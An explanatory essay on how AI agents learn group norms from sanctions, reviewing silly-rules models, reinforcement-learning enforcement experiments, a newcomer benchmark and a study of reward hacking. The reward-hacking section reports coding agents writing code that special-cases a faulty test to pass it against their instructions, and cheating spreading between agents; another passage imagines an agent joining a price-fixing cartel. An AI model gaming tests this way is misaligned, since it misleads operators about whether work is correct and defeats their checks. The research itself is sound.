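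A language model learns thousands of norms in training, but it can't tell from them whether a particular group of buyers objects to weekend offers. Hadfield thinks researchers have paid too much attention to how agents comply with norms and too little to what they punish, since punishment is what keeps a norm in place.

### Why silly rules can be useful

Some rules are hard to guess because they have no obvious purpose. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules from silly ones. A rule is important if obeying it directly benefits somebody else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it does not, as with a dress code. People who follow a silly rule may still care about it deeply.

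One example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. The one man who instead makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers is mocked for it. On nine foraging trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI system that learned arrow-making only from what helps an arrow fly would drop most of these practices and offend the community.

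Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model to explain why groups might benefit from such rules. Members meet in pairs, and one of them may become the victim of a violation while the other looks on. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is the kind of person who punishes violations, because the violation then doesn't happen, and loses 1 otherwise. Belonging to the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Nobody knows the true share, so each member estimates it from experience as

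α / (α + β)

where α counts the punishers met so far and β the non-punishers, with starting values that represent earlier beliefs. A member who starts with 30 and 20 puts the share of punishers at 60%, and one more non-punisher lowers this only to 59%. A member who starts with 1.2 and 0.8 has the same estimate but far less confidence in it, and a single non-punisher lowers it to 40%. Going by that estimate alone, the member should leave.

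Silly rules help because they give members more to observe. Members can tell whether a bystander is a punisher by seeing how they react to a breach of the dress code, and the victim has nothing at stake. The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members, 60% of them punishers, after the members' confidence had been shaken. When 90% of interactions concerned silly rules and those rules were easy to enforce, about 75% of the groups survived for 250 periods, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even if they survived. When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was better for members who were now losing by staying. But when members were already confident, they learned little from silly rules, which only added to the burden of enforcement.

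This assumes that anyone who enforces one rule enforces them all. If people enforced the dress code eagerly but ignored theft, watching them enforce the dress code would be misleading. The assumption seems reasonable for people, whose willingness to confront others may be a fairly general trait. It is less safe for software, because an owner can program an agent to enforce only some rules.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes an AI system could make if it treated all rules alike. It might expect speed limits to vary between places as freely as dress codes do. And in an emergency, when it could not follow every rule, it might break important rules as readily as silly ones. They also ask what happens to people's confidence if many artificial agents, such as self-driving cars, join a group and ignore its silly rules, since people would then have fewer chances to see whether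 anyone still enforces the important ones.

### Learning to punish poison-eaters

Researchers have also studied norms with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), eight agents at a time gathered berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took 100 steps to act, after which every berry gave the agent only 1 point. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which colour was poisonous.

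The agents could also fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In some versions of the game, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and whoever then hit it with the beam received 35 points, a net gain of 15. Another version also made one harmless berry taboo.

The agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. When there was one, they first became skilled at punishing offenders and only then learned not to offend. Adding the pointless taboo made them better at avoiding the poison. It also made their punishment more reliably accurate, whereas some groups with a single taboo went back to firing at agents that had done nothing wrong. But punishment reduced the group's reward, and the second taboo raised the total reward only in the middle stages of training. The journal version,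 *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), concludes that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general.

In this experiment, silly rules helped by giving agents more practice at aiming the beam and avoiding it, whereas in the earlier model they helped members learn about one another. The experiment also left out much of the newcomer's problem. The game itself marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them, so no agent had to work out the rule or lose reward by enforcing it.

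### Learning from everyone else's punishments

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave agents no ready-made rule. Sixteen agents planted and ate berries of three colours. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so all the agents gained if they settled on one. Half the agents earned double from red berries and half from green, and none preferred blue. An agent's colour showed what it had last planted, or that it had recently been eating, but nothing in the game marked any of these actions as wrong.

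Every agent received a record of each occasion when one agent could have zapped another, and whether it did. Passing up a chance to zap counted as approval. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a small network that predicted whether the group would punish a given agent. The agent received a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted punishment, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when the classifier didn't.

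Groups of these agents were better at settling on one colour than groups of ordinary learners, and collected more reward even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. In a second game, agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the public record.

The norms arose by accident. If agents happened to plant blue early on and zap those who didn't, the classifiers learned this pattern, the bonuses reinforced it, and the group settled on a colour that none of its members preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, and warn that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

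They also had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When they let learning continue in the second game, the group's reward rose quickly and then decayed. One possible reason is that once agents had stopped doing something, the record contained no more examples of it being punished, so the classifiers stopped labelling it as wrong. A newcomer to a well-behaved group has a similar difficulty, because there are few sanctions to learn from and the newcomer can't easily tell which common behaviours are compulsory.

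### A debate with an unstated entry rule

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this problem. A newcomer had to answer 50 difficult multiple-choice questions alongside two established agents. These agents helped by sharing their reasoning, but only if the newcomer's last message followed a rule that nobody had told it. Otherwise they replied "No response."

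The researchers used 48 invented norms that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. One required a lightning-bolt emoji in every message, and another required the made-up word "plok" instead of "therefore". The newcomer first watched the established agents talk to each other, then took part more and more as the questions went on. Its instructions were to find ways to restart the conversation if others were unwilling to engage.

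Given a record of its last ten debates, the newcomer still answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly, well below its score when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. It rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet instead of the small Gemma model used in most tests.

Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, which uses a second language model to rewrite the newcomer's messages before it sends them. They tried four designs:

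- **Direct Edit** rewrites the message to match past conversations between established agents.
- **Infer + Edit** first writes down what the rule seems to be, and then applies it.
- **Contrastive** looks for differences between messages that received answers and messages that received refusals.
- **Theory of Mind** also estimates what each established agent believes the rule to be.

All four helped, but the results varied widely with the model inside the module and the kind of norm.

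| Kind of norm | Example | Average rate of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Add a symbol or fixed phrase | Include a check mark | 61% |
| Control the form of the whole message | Write fewer than 30 words | 32% |
| Replace a word throughout | Write "drendal" for "and" | 30% |
| Use a word an exact number of times | Write "true" exactly twice | 17% |

Some of these failures may be errors in carrying out a norm the agent had learned. An agent can know that it must write "true" exactly twice and still miscount. But compliance sometimes varied even between rules that were equally easy to carry out. With the Qwen model, Direct Edit opened its messages with the required invented word 62% of the time when the word was "gramblix", but only 2% of the time when it was "zorbax".

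Direct Edit had the best average, at 61%, without using any sanctions data. It copied how insiders wrote, which shows that an agent can often comply without learning what the group punishes. It is also unclear how much of the modules' advantage came from their design, because the instructions for three of them mentioned a hidden rule or criterion, while the prompt for the newcomer with only a memory did not. Adding one sentence about unstated rules to that prompt would have made the comparison fairer.

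### Copying the habits along with the rule

Wynn and colleagues next tested whether the modules understood the norm or only imitated other agents. They gave individual established agents harmless habits that nobody enforced, such as using a star symbol or the word "velmish". The modules copied these habits too, and modules that followed the real norm better copied more of them. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the module's written description of the rule also included the star and the words "side" and "velmish". The designs that considered refusals copied the habits somewhat less.

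Imitating everything is a sensible strategy when it has no drawback, because the agent gets its answers, whereas one that experiments risks a refusal. To give copying a drawback, the researchers capped the newcomer's messages at 200 words, told it and its module about the limit, and gave the established agents wordy habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A newcomer that copied the sonnet would have little room left for the rule or the question.

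Accuracy and compliance both fell steeply. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules, both dropped by more than half. The fall was largest for the modules and models that had copied most before, so Wynn and colleagues infer that the agents kept copying. But sonnets also make a transcript harder to read, so confusion may explain part of the drop.

A better newcomer would have run experiments. Suppose insiders' messages contain four unusual features and exactly one is compulsory. The newcomer can send a message with only the first two. The compulsory feature is one of those two if the message gets an answer, and one of the other two if it is refused. A second message with only one of the two remaining candidates identifies it. With 16 features, this would take four messages. The modules instead always tried to make each message as much like an insider's as possible, and an agent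 that never omits a feature can't learn which ones are optional.

### What children copy

Psychologists call the copying of pointless actions over-imitation. As *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) recounts, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten first observed it in three- and four-year-olds who watched an adult get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. The children copied even the steps that visibly did nothing. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip such steps.

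The apes' method is better for opening boxes but would be a poor way to learn manners. Nobody can learn by experimenting alone that people clink glasses before drinking. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) reports the view that indiscriminate copying lets children pick up such conventions quickly. A child who repeats a useless step may be treating it as the proper way to do things.

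Wynn and colleagues argue that children, unlike the models, copy selectively. They cite a 2016 experiment by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues in which preschoolers copied fewer irrelevant actions when copying had a material cost. Other research weakens this contrast. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* (2012) notes that over-imitation, the copying of irrelevant actions, increases with age, and that adults reproduce such actions more faithfully than preschoolers. *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016) found high levels of over-imitation in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment, and described the results as consistent with nearly blanket copying. So copying alone doesn't show that the models lack normative competence. The stronger evidence is that telling them about the cost didn't help them.

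### An accepted cheat

The newcomers in *Reading the Room* had sanctions but no stated rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) instead gave agents a rule in plain words and tested whether they would keep it after seeing a teammate get away with breaking it.

The agents solved programming problems that each had one faulty test, so correct code always failed. They could fail honestly, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that recognised the test and produced the wrong answer needed to pass it. Their instructions forbade writing such code. Teams shared a record of earlier submissions, and an automatic check labelled each one accepted or rejected based only on whether it passed the tests. Vaid ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, most of them on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The table combines results from several of these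 experiments.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94–96% |

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, so even a rejected cheat made cheating much more common. One plausible reason rejection gave so little protection is that the automatic check also rejected correct code, which failed the faulty test. Where that check supplied the labels, "rejected" showed only that a submission had failed, not whether it was forbidden. Such a label gives agents no reason to behave well, just as a fine gives sellers none if it falls equally on the guilty and the innocent.

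The other reason is that the record contained working code. Vaid points out that a cheat in the record shows other agents how to cheat, as well as how the cheat was judged. Public sanctions helped the berry-planters because they already knew how to plant every colour. When an offence takes some ingenuity, publishing the case also teaches others how to commit it. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

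Agents seem to have treated the system's acceptance of code as permission to cheat. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading one extra sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

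Cheating could also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents, each seeing the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater raised cheating from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the other agents. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Warnings reduced cheating more than rejection did, provided they came early. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18. If the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after the warning. *Punish and Voice* (2013) similarly found that punishment increased people's cooperation more when it came with a message about the norm. These results give operators a reason to state the rule with every sanction rather than copy the silent treatment that human groups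 often use.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Therefore, not all language models tend to follow the group, though Vaid tested only one model from Anthropic.

### Writing norms in or reading them off

By one standard, the agents that copied the accepted cheat showed excellent normative competence. The stated rule forbade cheating, but the system rewarded it, and the agents correctly worked out which behaviour the system would accept. Drivers do the same when they learn that police tolerate 75 miles per hour on a road with a limit of 65. A dispute about how to align AI with human norms centres on this difference between what the rules state and what is accepted in practice.

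Most developers encode norms in advance by training a model on people's judgements of its answers or on a written document such as a constitution. Hadfield argues that values come out of continuing social processes, so a developer cannot extract and install them. A phrase such as "due process", for example, means little without courts to decide what it requires. Encoded norms also give poor results in unfamiliar contexts. Hadfield's example is a model that has learned not to draw only white men and is then asked to draw German soldiers of 1943. A human illustrator who was unsure would ask whether the client was a history professor or the creator of a musical like *Hamilton*.

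Norms also change. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) discusses robots that learn norms from collections of text such as children's stories. Stories from 20 years ago contain ideas about parenting that have since gone out of fashion, and a robot that can't discard them may help to keep them alive. Agents that learn from sanctions can also be stuck with old norms. The agents trained by Vinitsky and colleagues couldn't have learned a new norm once their classifiers were frozen.

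The main argument for encoding is that some communities have bad norms. Suppose the sellers in the air-filter market have quietly agreed to keep prices high, and refuse to share delivery vans with anyone who undercuts them. A normatively competent newcomer would infer that its low prices caused the refusals, and would raise its prices. By learning the local norm, it would have joined a cartel. An agent built to follow the law would refuse to join, even if the other sellers punished it.

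An agent that learns norms from sanctions is also open to manipulation by anyone who can punish it. A few accounts acting together could boycott every seller that supplied a competitor, and newcomers might infer that supplying that competitor breaks a market norm. Wynn and colleagues warn of the reverse risk, that agents able to adopt a group's unspoken conventions could find it easier to deceive and manipulate its members.

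Hadfield proposes giving agents institutions to consult. Her laboratory is experimenting with what it calls altars, sources that every agent knows the others will look to when deciding what to punish. In the market, a published ruling on weekend offers would save newcomers a week of silence and would be hard for a few conspirators to fake. The approach depends on the quality of the institution, because newcomers would learn the cartel's norm even faster if the cartel controlled the altar.

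Designers can combine encoding and learning by fixing the rules on serious matters and letting agents learn the rest locally. Vaid's results suggest that this is hard, because every agent in those experiments had the fixed rule in its instructions and most still gave it up when the record suggested that nobody enforced it. A combined design needs agents that can tell which rules a group's practice can change. Hart's rule of recognition lets officials make this distinction, so they don't treat a law as repealed because people break it. A programming agent could likewise ask whether an automatic check has any authority to cancel its operator's instructions. The seller's agent could treat the buyers' silence as good evidence about weekend offers, since buyers are entitled to welcome or refuse them, without treating any number of boycotts as permission to fix prices.
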